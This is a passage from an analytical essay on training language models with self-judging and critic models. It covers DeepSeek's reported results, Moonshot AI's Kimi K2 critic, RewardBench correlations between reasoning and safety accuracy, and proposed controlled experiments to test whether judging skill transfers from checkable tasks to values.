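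The report does include a controlled comparison for a different technique, training on data from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2.5 with and without this data, which raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6% to 83.2%. To test self-judging in the same way, researchers would train copies of one checkpoint on the same requests, using the model's own votes, shuffled votes or another model's votes. They would also measure the judge's accuracy on human-labelled pairs so that they could compare the trained model with its judge.

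Even without such a control, the report shows that a developer could include self-judging in the training of a very large model and get a good one. This is evidence against the view that the method inevitably ruins a model, although He and colleagues did see models collapse when rewards were based only on the models' own confidence or consistency. The report also shows that DeepSeek chose to rely on self-judging where it had no practical way to check answers automatically. Developers have little reason to publicise failed attempts, so a collection of similar reports would not show how often the method works.

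### Critics trained on checkable tasks

Developers can also try to improve the judge on tasks that have known answers, then use it on requests that have none. Moonshot AI did this with the critic for its Kimi K2 model. Developers hope that a model that gets better at judging proofs and programs also gets better at judging whether an answer is kind or harmful.

Practice on checkable pairs could improve what Young calls elicitation. It could teach a judge to read both answers carefully, apply the stated criterion and ignore the order, which would raise $\cos\theta$ for any value. Yuan and colleagues' model became a much better judge after training on examples of judging, though those examples came from human rankings of general quality. Checkable tasks seem less likely to raise $\rho$ for values, since a proof contains no information about which customs people find offensive. The practice could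 even make judgements worse if the judge learned to favour whichever answer reasons at greater length.

The existing evidence is indirect. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes transferred poorly from one benchmark to another, which suggests that what separates good answers from bad in one area often doesn't in another. The RewardBench scores in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* provide another rough check. Across the report's six single-verdict judges (three versions of GPT-4o, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-V3), accuracy on reasoning and accuracy on safety have a rank correlation of 0.6. Six models are too few for this to be reliable, and some correlation is expected because better models tend to do better at everything. DeepSeek-V3 itself came last on reasoning and third on safety.

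A proper test would start with two copies of one judge, both trained on the same pairs of mathematical and coding answers. Researchers would reward the first copy for picking the answer that a program had found correct, and the second only for giving its verdict in the required format. Both copies would then judge pairs of answers that people had labelled for obvious harm, considerateness and norms specific to one culture. The answers would be balanced for length and shown in both orders. With 2,000 pairs in each category and accuracies near 75%, the difference in accuracy between the copies would have a standard error of at most about 1.4 percentage points.

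Running the same probe on both copies would show whether any improvement came from better elicitation or better encoding. Researchers could then train a policy with each copy and check whether either policy ranked the human-labelled pairs better than its judge did. If there were an improvement on obvious harm but none on cultural norms, developers would know to use their human labels on the norms.
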